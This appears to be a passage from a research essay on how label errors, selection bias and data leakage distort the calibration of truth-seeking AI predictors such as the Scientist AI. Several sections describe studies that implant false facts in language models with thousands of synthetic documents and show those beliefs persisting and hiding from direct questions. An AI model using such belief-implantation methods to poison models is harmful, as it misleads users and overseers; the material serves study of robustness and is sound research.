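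### What false labels cost

A simpler truth-seeking predictor might learn directly from statements labelled true or false. The usual way to score such a model is *log loss*. If the model gives a statement probability $p$ of being true, its loss is $-\ln p$ when the statement is true and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is false. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. An answer of 50% always has a loss of 0.69, while an answer of 99.9% has a loss of 6.9 if the statement is false.

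Errors in the labels are called *label noise*. Suppose 12% of the claims labelled true in some field are false, and nothing in their wording distinguishes them from the others. All the labels say "true", so training pushes the model towards 100%. If it stops at 99.9%, its average loss against the truth is

$$0.88 \times 0.001 + 0.12 \times 6.908 \approx 0.83.$$

If it answered 88% instead, the loss would be about 0.37.

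| Model's answer | Loss against the truth | Loss against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| 88% | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The confident model does worse than one that always answers 50%. But if its developers tested it on claims from the same curator, they would see only the last column and choose the confident model.

### Why more test data doesn't help

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that when a label is wrong, a model that makes the same mistake gets credit for a correct answer.

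Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, work out what such labels do to a test of *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Let $a$ be the share of false statements that a labeller marks as true, $b$ the share of true statements that the labeller marks as true, and $m$ the real share of true statements in a group. The share labelled true is then

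$$a + (b-a)\,m.$$

A labeller who accepts every true statement and a fifth of the false ones will label 60% of a group of statements true when only half are. A model that gives each of these statements a 60% probability of being true will look perfectly calibrated but be overconfident by ten percentage points. A larger test set makes the 60% estimate more precise without moving it closer to 50%. A majority vote among labellers doesn't generally remove the error either.

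Recalibrating a model with labels that contain errors can make its calibration worse. In one of Hanada and Futami's experiments, models predicted incomes, and their probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points. Recalibrating them to simulated noisy labels increased the error to 9.2 points. When the researchers corrected for the labellers' estimated error rates before recalibrating, the error fell to 0.8 points.

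The same pattern appeared with real human labels on photographs of animals and vehicles. Recalibration reduced the apparent error from 2.8 points to 0.45 but moved the probabilities further from the reference labels. One version of the correction made the predictions worse on a different dataset.

To use the correction, a curator must know the labellers' error rates or estimate them from several labellers whose mistakes are independent. In science, sources' mistakes are often not independent. A textbook, a review and a database may all call a treatment effective because of the same trial, so a curator can learn little from their agreement about how often they are wrong.

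*LWCal* (2026) gives less weight to labels that contradict the model's own estimate. This could catch an isolated error, but not one that the model has also learned, because then the label and the estimate agree.

### Random errors and one-sided errors

The harm from wrong labels depends on which way they are wrong as well as how many there are. If every claim in a class is true but careless typing has flipped 12% of the labels to "false", a model trained on them would learn to give each claim an 88% probability of being true. It would be too cautious but would still favour the right answer, and its loss against the truth would be only 0.13. In the earlier example, the same share of labels was wrong, but every error was a false claim marked as true, and the loss was 0.83.

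Errors in scientific findings are mostly one-sided. Papers report mainly positive results, and the effects they report tend to be too large, so adding more papers doesn't cancel the errors.

Consistent errors are also harder for a model to reject than random ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some datasets and all followed one false rule in others.

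Krestnikov compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the total it gave to all the wrong solutions the error generator could produce. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a 50% share. In models with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the share was 59% after training with random errors and 49% after training with a consistent false rule. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the shares were about 54–57% with random errors and 49–51% with the false rule. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their own answers, 53% were correct after training with random errors and 36% after training with the false rule.

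The preference for correct answers is therefore modest even when the errors are random, and it was absent in the smallest models on the main dataset. Models did, however, prefer the correct answers to one false rule of a different design. Krestnikov had earlier proposed that models prefer whichever set of answers has the shorter description, but withdrew this explanation after further tests failed to support it.

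These models learned to continue text, so a truth-seeking predictor might behave differently. But the results suggest that scattered copying errors are less dangerous than a coherent mistaken theory. A model trained on the physics of 1880, for example, would have learned from thousands of mutually consistent statements about the ether.

### How far a false fact spreads

A false fact can also affect answers to questions that never mention it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a large language model on false facts, one at a time. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook pages. One of the false facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F; the usual temperature is 350°F.

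The researchers then set tasks in which the false fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model's answers mostly followed the false fact, and usually still did even when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false, or when a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

Blatant falsehoods were less stable than plausible ones. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A wrong finding that has passed peer review is unlikely to be this blatant, so it would probably persist, as the plausible falsehoods did.

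Training a model to accept the false facts took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. One wrong entry in a database would probably have much less effect on a model of this kind. A false finding repeated across a whole literature could have more.

Asking the model about the fact directly may not reveal the damage. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents and then had them play a game that depended on knowing capital cities. Even when a model answered a direct question with the correct capital, its choices in the game shifted towards the false one. In another experiment, they used misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models no longer repeated the posts' inflated number of arrests but still said people had been arrested for arson.

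Once a model has learned a false fact, its internal activity may be equally unhelpful for detecting that the fact is false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures how strongly words related to falsity show up in that activity while a model reads a statement. The original model scored 0.534 on false facts and 0.007 on true ones. A model trained on one of the false facts scored 0.006 on that fact but still 0.324 on other false facts.

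A curator could use this difference by splitting the data into parts and checking each record with a model trained only on the other parts. All copies of an error would have to be in the same part, or the checking model would have learned the error too.

### If most of science enters as claims

Bengio and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. Their design treats most scientific conclusions as communication acts, meaning records that someone made a claim, so later evidence can still change the probability that the claim is true. They make the same point about data that an attacker has planted.

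This removes the worst problem, the permanent zero, from most of the scientific record. But the model now has to estimate how far to trust each source, and errors in that estimate can be just as large. For example, suppose one paper reports that a claim is true, and the claim's prior odds were 1 to 10. The model gives the claim a probability of 83% if it assumes such papers are wrong 2% of the time, but only 29% if it assumes they are wrong 20% of the time.

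The model must learn these error rates from the data. It can compare a source's past claims with factual observations, which are plentiful for measurements and proofs but scarce for psychology and history. Where there are none, it can check whether sources agree. That works only if their errors are independent, which the model would also have to estimate. Each record includes the author, venue and date to help the model weigh sources, but these don't show which papers rely on the same data.

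Current language models don't reliably use such details. When Slocum and colleagues attributed their false documents to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, the results were about the same. It mattered much more that the documents were consistent and stated the false fact clearly. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the effect on some tests, perhaps because the documents also became more generic.

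*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reviews other recent studies, which find that the named source does affect a model's answers. The review distinguishes between a model that misjudges how reliable a source is and one that judges correctly but fails to use that judgment. It also notes that a single rating per source is too crude, because credibility depends on the claim. A medical journal could deserve a lot of trust about whether a treatment works and much less about how much it helps.

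*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) distinguishes between credibility that people presume from the type of source, such as a government or a newspaper, and credibility based on what third parties report about the source. A truth-seeking predictor would need a record of how often the source has been right about similar claims, which is a better guide than either.

None of these experiments tested the Scientist AI, whose training procedure forces the model to consider whether each reported claim is true. They show only that naming a source in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will weigh that source properly.

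Records of communication acts can also be false. If the software that converts the text misses the word "not", the dataset will record that a team reported an effect when the team reported none. The design treats such records as certain, but they need an error rate too.

### What the remedies cost

The strictest remedy is to admit only instrument readings, program outputs and proofs as facts. This keeps out most false findings, but it leaves the model with few direct facts about medicine or human behaviour. It also doesn't make $\varepsilon$ zero. In the audited database of thermodynamic measurements, 2.7% of the sampled values were wrong, though all were supposed to be copies of published numbers.

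Recording findings as claims, with their source and date, keeps far more information. But it also requires deciding which claims to trust, which is difficult, and tracing which ones depend on the same data.

Estimating an error rate for each class of record takes less work, and the estimate can be rough. In the example where 12% of the claims labelled true are false, a curator could train the model towards an estimated probability that a claim is true instead of 100%.

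| Curator's estimate of the share false | Model's answer | Loss against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.40 |
| 12% | 88% | 0.37 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.42 |

Estimates that are off by a factor of two still give most of the benefit. The main drawback is that every claim in a class gets the same probability, so a class should be narrow enough that its members are about equally reliable. "Large randomised trials with patient outcomes" is a more useful class than "medicine". Treating the records in a class as independent would also bring back the problem of shared errors.

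The last remedy is to remove a record after someone discovers that it is false. If the model had allowed a 2% chance of error, a curator could in principle undo an independent record by dividing the odds by the same factor of 49. If the model had treated the record as certain, the posterior would contain zeros that division can't reverse, and the calculation would have to start again from the prior. Bengio and colleagues describe later training runs on enlarged datasets that keep the earlier records. Correcting a false fact also requires removing it, because the false fact and its correction can't both stay in the data as certain truths.

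Retraining a large model for every correction would be expensive, so a curator would probably collect corrections and apply them together. Until then, the model would keep giving wrong answers. Training the existing model on corrective documents is a cheaper stopgap. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 to generate the documents for each fact they implanted, and the same method could presumably implant a true one. But Tian and Rizoiu found that a model can answer a direct question correctly and still make decisions based on the false fact, so the developers would also have to test the model on tasks that depend on the corrected fact.

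## How confident the model should be about unsettled questions

A truth-seeking predictor could learn from flawless records and still be overconfident about unsettled questions, because curated facts come from questions that people managed to answer, which were often the easier ones.

### Why settled questions are a poor guide

Suppose nutrition researchers have made 1,000 claims that some food or vitamin improves health, each supported by three small studies. For 400 of the claims, the effect would be large and quick, such as curing a deficiency disease within weeks, so a decisive trial is cheap. Researchers run those trials and find that 380 of the claims (95%) are true. The other 600 claims are about small effects that would take decades to appear. Nobody has tested these claims properly, and only 360 (60%) are true.

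A curator can label only the 400 settled claims. A model trained on them learns that three favourable studies mean a claim has a 95% chance of being true. It will look perfectly calibrated if its developers test it on other settled claims, but it will also give the open claims a 95% chance.

| Claims | Number | Share true | Model's answer | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 400 | 95% | 95% | 0.20 |
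| Open | 600 | 60% | 95% | 1.23 |

The model does much worse on the open claims than one that always answers 50%, which has a loss of 0.69. Adding more settled claims wouldn't help, because they contain no examples of small, slow effects. The model would have to infer that three small studies are weaker evidence for such effects.

Selection can also make a model too cautious. Trials of established treatments mostly test the doubtful ones, so a model that learned from these trials might doubt established treatments too much. A curator often can't tell whether selection will make a model too cautious or too confident, because that would require knowing the answers to the open questions.

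### How language models do on harder questions

The calibration of existing language models changes with the difficulty of the questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that they were 88% confident on average but right only 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance exam, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

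One test varied the difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. The models received a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at death, and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real chance from US life tables. In the hardest version, where the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, while the real chance was 9.6%.

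People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation is statistical. If confidence is only loosely correlated with accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. On the life-expectancy test, the five that reason before answering were much better calibrated than the other six. Their confidence averaged 53.5% and their scores 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the others. This result may not carry over to open scientific questions, because guessing an age at death to within a year is obviously hard, while an open question may look no harder than a settled one.

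Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a newer model on questions that really were open. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that uses calculus to study curved shapes. The model had to choose conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and give its estimate for each. It then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures, mostly because they were not clearly formulated or had already been solved. In five cases, the model had missed an existing solution.

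| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 remaining conjectures, but it solved 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. It often reduced a conjecture to a smaller problem that it then couldn't solve. But its ranking was informative, since about 71% of the time a conjecture it solved had a higher stated probability than one it didn't.

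The model estimated its own chances of success, not the chance that each conjecture is true, so its estimates are only indirect evidence about a truth-seeking predictor. The model also chose the problems itself. If it picked those with the highest estimates, it would have picked many that it had overestimated, which is another form of the winner's curse. Users of a truth-seeking predictor could easily introduce the same bias by looking for the open questions it is most confident about.

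Language models also have trouble reporting how strong the evidence for a claim is. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), 22 open models graded the evidence for medical claims on a four-level scale and did no better than chance. A simple statistical tool could partly recover the correct grades from the models' internal activity, but it relied largely on the wording of the claims and failed on new topics.

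### How many checks 99.9% requires

One way to justify high confidence in a claim is a good track record with similar claims. Suppose a model's confident answers are wrong at a rate $e$, and its developers check $n$ of them independently. The chance that they find no errors is $(1-e)^n$. The highest error rate that would still give them a 5% chance of finding none is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \qquad e \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

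After 300 checks without a failure, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. Justifying 99.9% confidence means lowering that upper bound to 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 checks without a failure. If one check fails, the required number rises to about 4,700.

Few fields have records that long. The SCORE programme tested 274 social science claims, and even if all of them had replicated, the upper bound would have been 1.1%. The real bound would be higher, because many of the claims came from the same papers and so weren't independent.

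The bound is the highest error rate that fits the record reasonably well, not the most likely one. It also applies to a class of claims. Direct evidence can justify much more confidence in a particular claim, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, without a record of 3,000 similar claims.

The checks also have to cover the same kind of question, so 3,000 correct answers about boiling points don't justify confidence about a politician's intentions. If nobody can check the answers to a kind of question, $n$ is zero and the track record gives no bound.

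### Conclusions that rest on many facts

Small doubts about individual facts add up when a conclusion needs all of them. If an argument rests on 50 independent facts and each is 98% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 36\%.$$

For a 95% chance that all 50 are true, each would have to be about 99.9% certain. Each would therefore need a record of about 3,000 checks or equally strong direct evidence.

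The conclusion may be more than 36% likely, because it can be true even if a premise is false. For example, the four-colour theorem is true, although Kempe's proof failed. A second, independent argument of the same length would raise the chance that at least one has only true premises to about 60%. The 36% figure would also change if the facts shared errors. If all 50 came from one source that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance that all are true would be 98%.

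The Scientist AI could handle such chains correctly. Its Explainer proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question, and its Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. The system then averages its answer over the cases where they are true and those where they are false, so a premise with a 2% chance of being false lowers confidence in the conclusion by the right amount. But if a curator has admitted the 50 premises as facts, the system treats each one as certain and ignores the 64% chance that at least one is false.

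### Whether a claim is true or will stay accepted

"Is this finding true?" and "Will scientists still accept it in 20 years?" can have different answers. Suppose 10% of the accepted findings in a field are false, researchers discover 2% of the remaining errors each year, and they never overturn a true finding. After 20 years they'll have found a third of the errors:

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

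That is 3.3% of all the findings. A well-calibrated model should therefore give a typical finding a 90% chance of being true, but a 97% chance of still being accepted in 20 years and a 94% chance of still being accepted in 50 years.

Forecasting whether a finding will be accepted therefore requires a hazard rate and a date as well as the probability that the finding is true. In fields where true findings also become obsolete, as some conclusions about liver disease did, a finding can be less likely to be accepted than to be true.

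### What the Scientist AI guarantee covers

Bengio and colleagues prove a result they call epistemic caution. With enough computation, cases where the Predictor is almost certain of a statement but the ideal posterior probability is lower become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask. For example, the Predictor would very rarely give a statement more than 95% when the posterior probability is below 90%. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor's answers to those questions approach the posterior as training continues.

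The guarantee compares the Predictor with the posterior, which is the best answer given the data, and not with the truth. If a Predictor were trained on everything physicists knew in 1880, and that evidence made the ether 99% probable, an answer of 99% would be perfectly cautious in this sense but wrong. More computation would bring the Predictor closer to the posterior, but only new evidence could bring the posterior closer to the truth. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that whether the data contain enough information to recognise a given danger is a "separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

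The framework also requires that the causal mechanisms behind future events already operated in the past. This is reasonable for the laws of physics. Light behaved the same way before and after Einstein. Only physicists' beliefs about it changed, and the framework allows beliefs to change. But a mechanism can exist without leaving a trace in the data. If a company invents a drug in 2030 that reacts badly with an older one, the reaction will follow chemical laws that have always held, but no earlier patient's record will contain it.

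The requirement is harder to meet for human behaviour. A model can't predict an election from the physics of brains, so it relies on higher-level patterns, such as how much voters trust video. Convincing fake videos could change that pattern even if human psychology stays the same.

The main defence is that the Predictor should learn causes instead of surface patterns, because one fact about the world can explain many separate reports. A model might learn why small nutrition studies sometimes agree on a false result, perhaps because journals reject studies that find nothing. It could then lower the 95% it assigns to the 600 open claims, which would be an advantage over a model that had only learned to count studies. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor will learn causes, and say developers should test this assumption, for example by inspecting the explanations the system proposes.

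Besides abstention, they recommend leaving a margin for errors in the system's estimates. In his 2025 talk, Bengio added a way to extend the guarantee to uncertain events by using statements about their probability. "There will be a flood next year" is neither certainly true nor certainly false today, but "the posterior probability of a flood is between 90% and 95%" is one or the other, and the system could determine which with enough computation.

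None of these remedies helps when the posterior is misleading, since even a correct statement about it can be a bad guide to floods. Learning causes may fail too. Questions often stay open because the data fit several explanations equally well. The right explanation may also be one that nobody has thought of, and a real system may never propose it because it can examine only a few explanations at a time.

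### Freezing the data at a past date

The most direct way to test whether a model's confidence carries over to open questions is to train it only on text written before a past date, such as the end of 2005, and ask it to predict which claims would last. Researchers would draw a random sample of claims from the textbooks and guidelines of the time, without looking at what happened to them later, and ask the model how likely each was to remain accepted until 2025. They would then compare its answers with the reversals that followed, and with a simple forecast that gave every claim the average survival rate.

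The model has to be asked whether a finding will still be accepted, rather than whether it is true. In the example where 10% of findings are false but researchers overturn only 3.3% of all findings in 20 years, a model that correctly gave each finding a 90% chance of being true would look underconfident, because almost 97% would survive.

No published study appears to have run the whole test on scientific findings, but some of the material for it already exists. The 408 trials that editors selected for family doctors between 2002 and 2005 have known outcomes up to 2019, although the editors chose them for quality rather than at random.

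The first round of the Center for Open Science's replication contest came fairly close to testing whether models can predict, when a paper is published, if its findings will replicate. No team beat a constant answer of 50%. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the replication results weren't public yet, so the teams' models couldn't have learned them. But the papers had been out for years, so the models could have learned from later criticism of them.

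The overconfidence in the contest's third round may be an example of calibration failing to carry over. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams may have anchored their predictions to the first two rounds, in which 52% and 55% of the claims replicated, compared with 46% in the third.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) uses 317 real reversals, 87 of them in medicine, to test whether an outdated document given to a model overrides the correct answer. A model could do well on this test by remembering the reversals, without being able to predict one.

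### Leaked knowledge of the future

The main obstacle to a frozen test is that modern models have already been trained on text about the outcomes. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a model to answer as if it were 2005 doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later years. Later information also gets through when the model's web searches are restricted to earlier dates, a problem that *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examines.

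*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) shows how much leaks can distort a score. Four language models predicted whether 675 large cancer trials would run to completion or stop early. Each trial's public record included a patient count from after the trial had ended, though the record seemed to describe only the trial's design. Trials that stop early enrol fewer patients, so the count revealed part of the answer. Ranking trials by this count divided by the planned number put a completed trial above a stopped one 75.5% of the time, without any AI. The planned number alone did no better than chance.

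Removing the leaked number didn't stop the models from recalling trials from their training data. Given only a trial's design, without its title, they could name its exact registration number in 43% to 69% of cases. Fezzi therefore also tested them on 136 trials whose outcomes became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended. With patient numbers withheld, GPT-5.5 ranked a completed trial above a stopped one 84% of the time on the old trials and 65% of the time on the new ones. Some of the drop may come from differences between the two sets, since all the old trials had published results and many of the new ones didn't.

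The test covered whether trials were completed, not whether the treatments worked, but it shows that a model can rank trials fairly well and still give poor probabilities. On the old trials, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 0% or 100% in 85% of cases, and its Brier score was worse than it would have been if it had always given the average completion rate from earlier trials.

Even a partial memory of the outcome can greatly inflate a model's forecasting score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as a pull on the forecast towards the real outcome. Suppose a forecast without the leak would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. The squared error is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to $0.3^2 = 0.09$.

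In their model, leaks inflate scores most when the outcome was surprising and the training data covered it well. Reversals of famous findings meet both conditions, so a frozen test on scientific claims would be unusually vulnerable to inflated scores.

Researchers usually check for leaks by testing whether a model does better on events from before its training data ended than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can't separate memory from ordinary knowledge of recent events. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training data ended, so none could have remembered the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, because their background knowledge was fresher. Researchers can instead look for a sudden jump in error at the date the training data ended, or compare the model with a similar one that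 couldn't have seen the answers.

Another solution is to train models only on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several such models, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, whose versions have cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. Talkie, one of the largest, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1930. Its developers used older software to turn scanned pages into text, because modern AI tools can insert present-day facts by mistake.

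These models could run a frozen test, but they are much smaller than today's best models and were trained to continue text, not to estimate truth. If one of them failed to foresee reversals, a stronger model might still succeed. Hindsight can also enter through the choice of questions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests how surprising 2,344 historical events are to such models, and notes that a modern AI model picked the events, which favours those that are still well known. A modern curator choosing "important claims of 1913" could likewise leave out those that everyone has since forgotten.

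### The cost of too much doubt

Developers could overreact to these limits by making a model doubt everything. A model that assigned 55% confidence to every social science claim, roughly the share that replicated in SCORE, would be well calibrated for claims of that kind but nearly useless, because its estimates wouldn't distinguish strong claims from weak ones.

Suppose a field has 100 claims with strong evidence, of which 95% are true, and 100 with weak evidence, of which 15% are true. Overall, 55% of the claims are true.

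| Model | Strong claims | Weak claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the field's average | 55% | 55% | 0.248 |
| Uses the evidence | 95% | 15% | 0.088 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. The second scores better because it has higher *resolution*, the part of the Brier score that measures how well a model separates true claims from false ones. Developers who tested only calibration couldn't tell the two apart.

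The share of a field's claims that are true is a good starting estimate for a claim when nothing else is known about it, but evidence should move that estimate. If half of the field's claims are true, two successful independent replications that each multiply the odds by 16 raise a claim's probability from 50% to 99.6%. Errors shared by the replications would justify a somewhat lower estimate, but not a return to 50%.

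Language models are already underconfident on some questions, as Michael and colleagues found with science trivia. Lowering the confidence of every answer by the same amount would therefore make the models' confidence less accurate on easy questions. A better correction uses the error rate at each confidence level for each kind of question, although it can go out of date when the questions change.

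Too much doubt can even make a system less safe. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a serious harm too much compared with saying nothing. Suppose the true chance of harm is 1% if the system answers and 0.001% if it doesn't. Answering multiplies the odds of harm by about 1,000, so a guardrail that allows at most a tenfold increase would block the answer. If a cautious developer moves every probability a twentieth of the way towards 50%, the two chances become 3.45% and 2.50%. The odds then rise by a factor of only 1.4, and the guardrail lets the answer through.

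Withholding answers can also cause harm. The safety argument rests on the assumption that saying nothing is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues note that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis. For example, a doctor who asks whether two drugs are safe to combine still has to treat the patient if the system declines to answer.
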